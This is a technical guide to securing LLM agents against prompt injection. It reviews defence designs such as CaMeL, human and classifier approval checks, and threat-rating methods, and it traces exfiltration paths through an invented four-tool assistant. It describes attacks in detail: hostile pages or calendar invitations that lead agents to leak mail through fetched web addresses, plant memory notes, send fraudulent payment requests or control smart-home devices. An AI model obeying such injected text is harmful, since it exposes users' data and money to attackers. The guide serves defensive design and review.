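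In plan-then-execute, the model writes a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, and the software allows only those calls. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to a manager, hostile text in the calendar can't add a second email or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says. The planned calls can also be enough for an attack. For an assistant that tidies files, the plan might allow searching for files and moving them, and hostile text could lead the agent to move private files to a public network drive.

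Map-reduce gives each untrusted document to a separate model that has no dangerous tools. If the agent is looking for this month's invoices, each model answers only yes or no for one file, and the software collects the matching files. A hostile file can get itself wrongly included, but it can't affect how the agent treats the others.

The dual LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023, generalises this. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing their contents. In code-then-execute, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a program. The sixth design, context minimisation, removes the user's prompt from the context once it is no longer needed. This helps when the user is the attacker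 or has pasted in hostile text, so it matters less for a fetched page.

Closing a path limits some agents more than others. An email assistant loses little by planning its actions before it reads untrusted text, because those actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. A coding agent loses more. In the safest design Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose for one, the quarantined model reduces outside documentation to a strict description of functions, for example with names of at most 30 characters, so the agent never sees the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. The researchers conclude that developers can secure agents built for one application, but that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees with current models.

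### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, is the best-known working version of code-then-execute. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
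3. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

If the user asks for the supplier's price to go to a colleague, the program fetches the page, has the quarantined model extract the price, and emails the result. The program contains no mailbox search, so the hostile paragraph can't cause one. The paragraph could still make the quarantined model return a false price or a misleading sentence, and the policy would have to specify whether text from that page may go to that colleague.

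CaMeL offers two protections. Because it separates the models, untrusted text can influence which branch of the program runs but can't add a call that the program doesn't contain. Its labels and policies are meant to stop the program from sending private data to the wrong person. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) measures how much each protection contributes on the banking tasks in AgentDojo. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a call or a file that the user's task would never involve, so separating the models is generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the user's own plan could serve the attacker, and safety depended on the policies.

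CaMeL blocked every attack with the policies on, but it completed only 18 of 48 attempts at the ordinary tasks (37.5%), about half as many as with them off. Some attacks succeeded with the policies off. In two runs, the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whichever action the file named, so untrusted text could determine the action even though the separation between the models was intact.

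*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar loss of usefulness across all of AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the competing system the paper presents. The researchers therefore had an interest in the result, and they had to adapt CaMeL's published code to run the test.

Garby and colleagues also found two leaks in CaMeL's labelling. As a simplified example of the first, a program can start with a public note saying "the customer is rich" and change it only if the balance turns out to be low. CaMeL marks the note as secret only if the change happens, so when the balance is high, the note stays public and an email that depends on it reveals that the balance is high. The other leak is in the code that retries a program after a refusal. Each refusal or approval can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and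 repeated attempts can reveal the rest. The privileged model writes its program before any hostile text arrives, so an attacker would have to hope for a request that produces such code. Even so, CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its labels cover every flow, and these two leaks are flows they miss.

Nikolaou's team extends CaMeL by checking each program before it runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, turns the program into a map of all the steps it could take and compares the map with rules such as this one:

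AG(*send money* ⇒ ¬(*recipient tainted* ∨ *amount tainted*))

AG means "at every point of every possible run". Under the rule, whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from untrusted text. Because the check happens in advance, an unsafe program fails before it has changed anything, and the privileged model can try to repair it. CaMeLoT can also require something to happen eventually, such as the agent closing every security ticket it opens. CaMeL's policies can't naturally express this because they check one call at a time. However, CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

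CaMeL's protection does not automatically extend to several agents working together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without policies. The user asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A hostile instruction in the applicant database passed safely through two agents as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as its user's words and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

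The repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On the team's benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. A reviewer who saw only the 0.2% might have thought the path was nearly closed, even though the team had a working attack on it. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest with the strongest models.

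Browsing agents are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before every step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a program in advance to cover the situations the agent might meet, such as a cookie banner or a failed click. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

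A page could still steer these agents between the planned branches. In one attack, the agent clicked an advertisement that imitated a cookie banner and ended up on the attacker's site. CaMeL's policies are of little help here because, while a policy can allow or block an email based on its recipient, a click might accept cookies or delete an account, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues conclude that any defence against this kind of steering will be probabilistic.

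### People and classifiers as the last check

When code can't decide whether a call is safe, developers usually ask the user. Anthropic tested how well this works before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

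Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the other figures follow:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a person and the classifier had both checked every command, they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), barely more than the classifier alone. People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5%). That is well below their overall rate, so people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

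Testers also became less careful. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may be because people who approve everything quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

The study has other limits. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose by approving a bad command. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw one dangerous command, and a different selection of commands could have changed both rates. Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the classifier. The comparison also did not measure how many safe commands the classifier blocks, which has to be weighed against the 89%.

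People may review requests better when they have to approve less often. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents. Many of those rejections probably concern the plan's quality rather than security, but they suggest that people read plans, which favours asking for approval once, before the agent reads any untrusted text. Even a careful reader can miss an attack, because, as Beurer-Kellner's team points out, an agent can hide private data in an email using characters that don't appear on the screen.

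A classifier doesn't get tired, but attackers can study it. Apollo Research, whose synthetic attacks Anthropic used to strengthen auto mode, retested the classifier partly on attacks it had kept from Anthropic. Among these, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure also includes attacks Anthropic had seen, and only Anthropic has published the results. An update can make a classifier worse at some attacks while improving it overall, so a company that relies on one has to repeat its tests after each change.

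A control's name can make it sound deterministic when it is probabilistic. Auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve anything in a category called "hard denies", which includes sending secrets to an outside service. But the classifier first has to recognise that a command belongs in that category, so the control is still probabilistic.

### Do only deterministic limits count?

Willison argues that the only reliable way to prevent data theft is to remove one of the three capabilities in the lethal trifecta. He praised Lockdown Mode because it restricts the outbound channel without depending on an AI system that an attacker could deceive. He accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

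Anthropic and OpenAI defend the use of several imperfect layers. Anthropic compares auto mode with how people use Claude Code in practice, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. A stricter control wouldn't protect those users if they switched it off too. OpenAI considers Lockdown Mode unnecessary for most users. Willison quotes its security chief, Dane Stuckey, as saying that the protection is worth the lost functions for people at higher risk because of who they are or what data they handle.

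Adding layers helps less when they miss the same attacks. Suppose one layer misses 10% of attacks and another misses 5%. Together they miss 0.5% if their failures are independent, but 5% if every attack that gets past the better layer also gets past the other. The overlap between testers and the classifier suggests that companies shouldn't assume independence, and an attacker who adapts to the whole system will look for text that passes every layer.

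The two sides partly answer different questions. Willison's standard determines whether a path is closed, and by that standard auto mode closes none. A company deciding whether to accept an open path also has to consider how bad the call would be, whether anyone could undo it and what it would give up by imposing the strict limit. If the supplier agent's users write only to colleagues, they lose little when its developers fix the allowed recipients in code, so the developers have little excuse for relying on a classifier to stop mail to strangers. For an agent that has to click through any website, no comparable limit exists yet. Its developers can keep it out of the user's important accounts or accept that an attack from a hostile page may sometimes succeed.

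## What does the written review record?

The written review records one finding for each path from a hostile page to a damaging call. Its readers include the developer who fixes the path, the manager who decides whether to release the agent with the path open, and whoever reviews the agent after its next change. Most of them were not at the original review, so each finding has to let them follow the path, repeat the test and see who accepted which risk.

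### The fields of a finding

| Field | What reviewers write | Why they need it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where the hostile text enters, and everyone who can write there | A wiki that only staff edit becomes a different source once customers can post to it |
| Preconditions | What must be true before the attack can start | Removing a precondition may be the cheapest fix |
| Steps | Every call and every movement of text, in order | A developer can compare each step with the code |
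| Final call | The tool and its arguments | The same tool may be harmless with other arguments |
| Harm | Who loses what, and whether anyone can undo it | A manager has to weigh the harm against the cost of a fix |
| Existing checks | Each check on the path, and whether it is deterministic or probabilistic | Only a deterministic control can close the path |
| Test evidence | Results with the stub and the real model, with the date, software version and number of runs | Someone else can repeat the test |
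| Decision | Remove, restrict or accept, with the reason | Without it, an accepted risk looks the same as a forgotten one |
| Owner | One named person | Someone has to answer for the fix |
| Residual risk | The harm still possible after the decision | This is what the manager agrees to live with |
| Reopening change | Any change that would make the decision wrong | Developers can look for it before they make the change |

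Reviewers also write findings for closed paths, because a later change can reopen them. For example, Hardy's compiler was safe until someone gave it an additional permission.

The steps have to include what the user does. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants with text in the titles of calendar invitations. In one attack, the assistant read the hostile title when the user asked about upcoming events. It did nothing unusual until the user said "thank you", then opened the windows in the user's home. Google's design prevented the calendar agent from starting the home-control agent directly, but the calendar agent's output went back to the model that coordinated both, which could start either one. A finding could correctly list Google's restriction as an existing check, but the restriction did not block this path.

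*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides another attack from the same study into stages like those of a malware attack. Initial access is the calendar invitation, privilege escalation is the text that persuades the model to take on a new role, and the final action is the assistant streaming video of the user. The attack had no reconnaissance stage. The stages make attacks easy to compare, but the privilege escalation stage adds little to a design review because reviewers already assume that the model will obey injected instructions. Reviewers would also have to add the decision, the owner and the change that would reopen the review.

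### An invented assistant with four tools

The following assistant is invented, and so are its test results. A small company plans to give it to all staff:

| Tool | Arguments the model chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `web_fetch` | The full web address | Reads any public page |
| `search_mail` | Search terms | Reads any message in the user's mailbox |
| `send_mail` | Recipients, subject, body | Sends a plain-text message from the user's address without asking |
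| `save_memory` | The text of a note | Stores the note, which the software adds to the context of every later session |

The chat window displays only plain text, so an answer can't load an image from an outside server. A classifier scans each fetched page for planted instructions, but it can miss some, so the reviewers note it and keep tracing which tool calls a page could cause.

Suppose an employee asks for a summary of a page that an attacker controls. The reviewers find four paths:

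1. **Mail to the attacker.** The agent searches the mailbox for a contract and calls `send_mail` with the attacker's address as the recipient.
2. **Mail content in a web address.** The agent finds the contract in the same way, then calls `web_fetch` with an address on the attacker's server that includes the contract's terms. The attacker reads them in the server's log.
3. **A saved instruction.** The agent calls `save_memory` with an instruction from the page. A week later, the user asks about an invoice. The note is already in the context, and the agent searches the mailbox and sends out what it finds.
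4. **A fraudulent message.** The agent writes to the company's accounts department in the user's name and asks it to pay a supplier's next invoice into a new bank account.

The developers propose limiting recipients to the user's existing contacts. Before `send_mail` runs, ordinary code will check every recipient against the contact list and reject the message if any is missing.

This closes the first path for an attacker who is not a contact, as long as the check includes copied recipients and only the user can add contacts. The second condition is easy to miss because some mail programs automatically add anyone the user replies to, which could include an attacker. The reviewers therefore ask for a list that only the user can edit. The agent could still send the contract to a dishonest supplier who is already a contact, and the reviewers record this as residual risk.

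The limit narrows the fourth path. The agent can no longer write to a bank or customer the user has never dealt with, but it can still write to the accounts department, which is almost certainly in the contact list.

The second path stays open because it doesn't use `send_mail`. The third also stays open because the agent can still save the instruction. In the later session, the agent can't email a stranger, but it can put mail content in a web address or write to a colleague.

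| Path | With the recipient limit | A further limit that would close it | What users would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail to the attacker | Closed unless the attacker is a contact | Refuse `send_mail` once the session has fetched a page | Emailing a summary of a page |
| Mail content in a web address | Open | Refuse `web_fetch` once the session has searched the mailbox | Looking up a page mentioned in an email |
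| Saved instruction | Open | Save only text the user typed | Notes that summarise pages or mail |
| Fraudulent message | Narrowed to contacts | Refuse `send_mail` once the session has fetched a page | Emailing a summary of a page |

The limit on `web_fetch` closes the second path only if the limit on `save_memory` is also in place. If the agent could still save any text, it could search the mailbox in one session, save the contract's terms as a note, and put them in a web address in the next session before searching any mail.

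Staff want the assistant mainly for emailing summaries, so the company accepts the risk from the fourth path. Its accounts department already phones suppliers to confirm new bank details. That check makes a successful attack less likely but doesn't rule it out, so the path stays open. The head of finance signs the acceptance.

### One complete finding

This is the full finding for the second path, written after the developers added the recipient limit:

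| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | 2. Mail content leaves in a fetched web address |
| Source | Any page that `web_fetch` loads. Its owner can write there, and so can anyone who can post a comment on it |
| Preconditions | The user asks about the page, and the mailbox is connected. The attacker needs no account and no knowledge of the user |
| Steps | (1) `web_fetch` loads the page, and its text enters the context. (2) The model calls `search_mail` for "contract", and the results enter the context. (3) The model writes the contract's terms into an address on the attacker's server. (4) `web_fetch` requests that address, and the server logs it |
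| Final call | `web_fetch`, with an address at `attacker.example` that ends in the contract's price and end date |
| Harm | Disclosure of any message in the user's mailbox. Nobody can undo it. The same page can be used against every employee who asks about it |
| Existing checks | Page classifier: probabilistic. Recipient limit: deterministic, but not on this path |
| Test evidence | 5 October 2026, build 41. Stub: one run; the planted code reached the test server. Real model: 20 runs with four hostile texts; no request reached the server |
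| Decision | Fix before release. Code will refuse `web_fetch` for the rest of a session once `search_mail` has run. Code will save only text the user typed (finding 3) |
| Owner | The assistant's engineering lead, by name |
| Residual risk | The agent can still send out the user's request and saved notes, because both are in the context before any mail search. The head of operations accepts this |
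| Reopening change | Another tool can contact outside servers; mail can enter the context without `search_mail`; the chat window displays images; `save_memory` accepts other text |

Even if the 20 failed runs with the real model were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. The stub's single run is enough to show that the path is open.

The finding stays open until the developers make both changes and the stub's request fails. Testers should also try the two-session version, in which the stub saves mail content as a note and fetches the address the next day.

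Even if the agent can't fetch pages after reading mail, a hostile page could still get a salary table that an employee has pasted into the request. The residual risk entry matters here because a manager who read only the decision might assume that nothing private could leave.

### Components or scenarios?

The four findings came from following attacks across the whole design. Many security teams instead check one component at a time against STRIDE, a list of threat types (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege). Schneider (2026) argues in *Threat modeling agentic AI* that every component of an agent can pass this kind of review even though the agent leaks data.

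Schneider's example is EchoLeak, a since-fixed attack on Microsoft's Copilot that researchers at Aim Labs demonstrated in 2025. An attacker sent an email with invisible instructions, and nobody had to open it. When the user later asked Copilot to summarise recent mail, it retrieved the email and leaked private data through an image address in its answer. In his reconstruction, a component review would have found that the mail connection was authenticated, the retrieved text was filtered, access to the model was controlled, and the tools checked permissions.

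The invented assistant could pass in the same way. Its mail tools use the employee's login, `web_fetch` reads only public pages, and `save_memory` writes only to the employee's notes. The second path works even when each tool does only what its designers intended.

Schneider follows each attack through five zones: inputs, planning, tools, memory and messages between agents. He draws the most serious attacks as attack trees, with the attacker's goal at the top. Each branch shows whether the attacker needs all of the conditions below it or only one. To obtain an employee's mail in a single session, the attacker needs hostile text in the context, mail in the context and an outbound channel, which can be either an email or a web address. The recipient limit removes the email branch for strangers, but the tree shows that they can still obtain the mail through a web address.

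The contrast with STRIDE is partly with a narrow use of it, one component at a time. Schneider says that applying STRIDE to the whole attack path would expose EchoLeak. Component reviews also find faults that a scenario can miss, such as a recipient check that ignores blind copies or a note store that other employees can read. In his conference slides, *Every Component Passed Review*, Schneider recommends keeping STRIDE for finding such faults. Reviewers can use scenarios to find attack paths and STRIDE to examine the controls meant to block them.

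The slides also suggest giving each probabilistic control a bypass rate and using those rates to calculate how likely the attacker is to reach the goal. They give no source for the example rates, such as a classifier that blocks about 85% of attacks. A probability calculated from a tree of such guesses would look more precise than the evidence justifies.

### Rating harm and likelihood

Reviewers with dozens of findings need a way to decide which to fix first. Nassi and colleagues adapted a method called threat analysis and risk assessment from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars, and used it to rate 14 threats to people who use Gemini at home.

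They scored impact on four scales (financial, operational, safety and privacy), each from negligible to critical, and used the highest of the four. For example, leaking a user's emails is critical for privacy, while deleting a calendar event is a minor operational harm because the user can put it back. Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3. Higher scores mean that the attack needs less equipment, expertise, prior knowledge, preparation or help from the user, or that the attacker has more opportunities. A table then combines impact and likelihood into a risk rating:

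| Rating | Threats |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, a self-spreading attack |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details, phishing |
| High | Abusive content, turning on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user |
| Medium | Spam, deleting events, downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation |

The paper says 73% of the threats rate high or above, but ten of the 14 do, which is 71%. The 73% would match 11 of 15 if the video attack counts twice because the researchers delivered it by both invitation and email. The text also rates the impact of disinformation as minor, while the summary table rates it as negligible. That difference moves the threat from medium to low, so one careless entry can change a rating.

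The ratings after mitigation are less certain. The researchers lowered every threat to medium or below by assuming that, with a set of proposed defences in place, an attacker would need a cluster of GPUs, expert knowledge, details of the defences and months of preparation. They did not test this assumption, and adaptive attacks have beaten many published defences that looked strong at first. Under that assumption, the six factors average 7/6, or about 1.17, which is just under the 1.2 cut-off and so counts as "unlikely". If preparation took less than a month, the average would be 1.33 and stealing emails would rate high instead of medium.

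This way of scoring likelihood also does not reflect the benefit of the recipient limit in the invented design. An attacker needs the same skill and equipment to send a fraudulent message to a contact as to a stranger, so the fourth path's rating stays the same. Reviewers can still use the impact scales, which cover safety and financial loss as well as privacy. A company would have to change the dollar thresholds, since the method counts any loss above $10,000 as critical.

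### Shared labels and scores

Reviewers often label their findings using public catalogues so that others can compare them. OWASP (2025), a non-profit security community, released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with codes such as ASI01 for an attacker redirecting an agent's goal. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), whose version 1.1 came out the same month, catalogues threats and mitigations. The second path in the invented design would carry ASI01 and ASI02, the code for tool misuse. The saved instruction would also carry ASI06, for memory and context poisoning.

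MITRE, an American research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a collection of attackers' techniques and real cases involving AI systems. An ATLAS identifier in a finding identifies the known technique an attacker would use, but not whether it would work against this design. Two agents can have the same identifiers even if only one of them leaks data.

Reviewers can also use labels to find suggested controls. Schneider describes OWASP's May 2026 mapping between its Top 10 and AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents. OWASP cautions that the mapping "identifies relevance, not sufficiency", so an agent can meet a listed requirement and still have a path from a fetched page to a damaging tool call. AIUC-1 changes every quarter, and Schneider found that one requirement in the mapping had already been retired. Reviewers should therefore record the version of any catalogue next to its label.

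The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores the severity of a technical flaw from 0 to 10. Schneider's slides list EchoLeak's score as 9.3. Version 4.0 scores effects on the vulnerable system separately from effects on connected systems, which suits agents because much of the harm happens elsewhere. But CVSS is awkward for a design review because every tool in the invented assistant works as intended. Reviewers would have to decide whether the vulnerable system is the assistant, the mailbox or both, and their choice could change the score.

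OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adjusts a CVSS 4.0 score for the properties of agents. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. The calculation is:

uplift = (10 − *C*) × (*F* / 10) × *T*

AIVSS = (*C* + uplift) × *M*

Here *C* is the CVSS score. *F* is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for properties such as autonomy, tool access and lasting memory. *T* is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if neither applies. *M* is 1 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation and 0.67 for strong mitigation.

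In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant so that it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1, but the ratings for the agent's properties add up to 6.5, which raises the final score to 7.1, or high. Those ratings include a full point for self-modification, because the agent's goal changes. Under the scoring guide, however, only agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code, get a full point. An assessor who gave half a point would get a final score of 6.7, which is medium.

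The mitigation factor can also mislead, because even strong mitigation lowers a score by only a third. OWASP set this limit, which it describes as provisional, because it considers it impossible to remove all the risk an agent adds. Its example of tool misuse scores 9.9 without mitigation and would still score 6.6 if ordinary code made the call impossible. All ten of OWASP's worked examples assume no mitigation and score high or critical, so the severity bands would do little to rank them.

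OWASP warns against averaging scores or treating 9.7 as worse than 9.4, because the scores give only a rough order. The same objection applies to adding up the ten ratings and to averaging the six likelihood factors in the Gemini study. Reviewers can sort a long list by score, but they still need the finding itself. OWASP's standard report format has no separate fields for the steps of a path, the owner or the decision. The OWASP team is also developing a decision-tree method, which could suit reviewers better because it ends in a choice about what to do.

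### Would another team find the same paths?

The publications behind these methods provide little evidence on this question. Schneider draws on his own reviews and does not compare how many flaws component reviews and scenarios find in the same system. The Gemini ratings come from the team that carried out the attacks. OWASP's ten examples show how to calculate a score, but no second group scored them independently.

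In December 2025, OWASP asked contributors to AIVSS to rank its ten categories of risk by severity. The average scores differed by at most 31% of the possible range, which OWASP takes as a sign that the risks are closely linked. But averages are also close when people disagree, so the survey doesn't show that the contributors agreed. They ranked goal manipulation among the most severe risks, although OWASP's example of it has the lowest score of the ten examples, which may be because it is a mild case.

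A company can estimate how many paths its own reviewers miss by having two of them list paths separately before they meet. Suppose one finds eight paths and the other six, with four on both lists, making ten different paths. If the reviewers work independently and all paths are equally easy to find, the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12, so they have probably missed about two. The true total is likely to be higher because both reviewers will tend to miss the same obscure paths.

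### Who takes part, and when?

One person probably won't know enough to fill in every field. For the invented assistant, a developer knows what the code checks, the mail administrator knows what the credentials can reach, and someone from accounts knows what would happen to a false payment request. A security reviewer leads the tracing and writes the findings. The manager responsible for the assistant decides which residual risks to accept, because the reviewer won't bear the loss. OWASP also expects the system's owners to define acceptable risk.

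Onofri suggests a card game for groups that include people with no security training. Each player draws a card describing a threat and decides whether it applies to the diagram on the table, and the other players can join in. The player scores a point if the threat is real. The cards cover a model and its inputs, outputs and training data, so the group would still need to trace the paths between tools. Onofri also warns against importing a ready-made threat model without validating the results.

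The first review should take place while the assistant exists only as a design. The group meets again before release, once the testers have results from the stub. OWASP recommends that a committee approve high-risk agents before release and that low-risk ones follow a faster route. Its full proposal includes a governance board of senior executives and a separate classification committee, which would be too much for a small company with one assistant.

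### What triggers a repeat?

After release, the reopening entries tell developers which changes need another look. In the invented design, four kinds of change would affect the findings differently:

| Change | Example | What reviewers do |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | A calendar tool that can invite outsiders | Trace a new outbound channel, since an invitation can contain mail content |
| Wider credentials | `search_mail` can also read the shared accounts mailbox | Rate the harm again, and ask the manager to accept it again |
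| New content source | The assistant starts reading customers' support tickets | Trace every damaging call again, because an attacker no longer needs anyone to ask about a hostile page |
| Model change | The developers replace the model with a newer one | Repeat the tests with the real model, and check whether its provider has added any tools |

OWASP also recommends repeating the review when new attack techniques appear, and regularly, such as every quarter or year. A new technique can reopen a finding even if nobody has changed the agent. When Paul showed that Claude could spell out a name by following links, any company that relied on the same limit had a reason to check its own agent.

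A model change should not reopen a path that ordinary code has closed. The change matters most for findings that someone accepted because the old model had resisted every hostile text. Developers can sometimes replace a model by editing one line of a configuration file, which makes the change easy to overlook. The company can set its code repository to require the security reviewer's approval for any edit to that file, the list of tools, or the tools' credentials.
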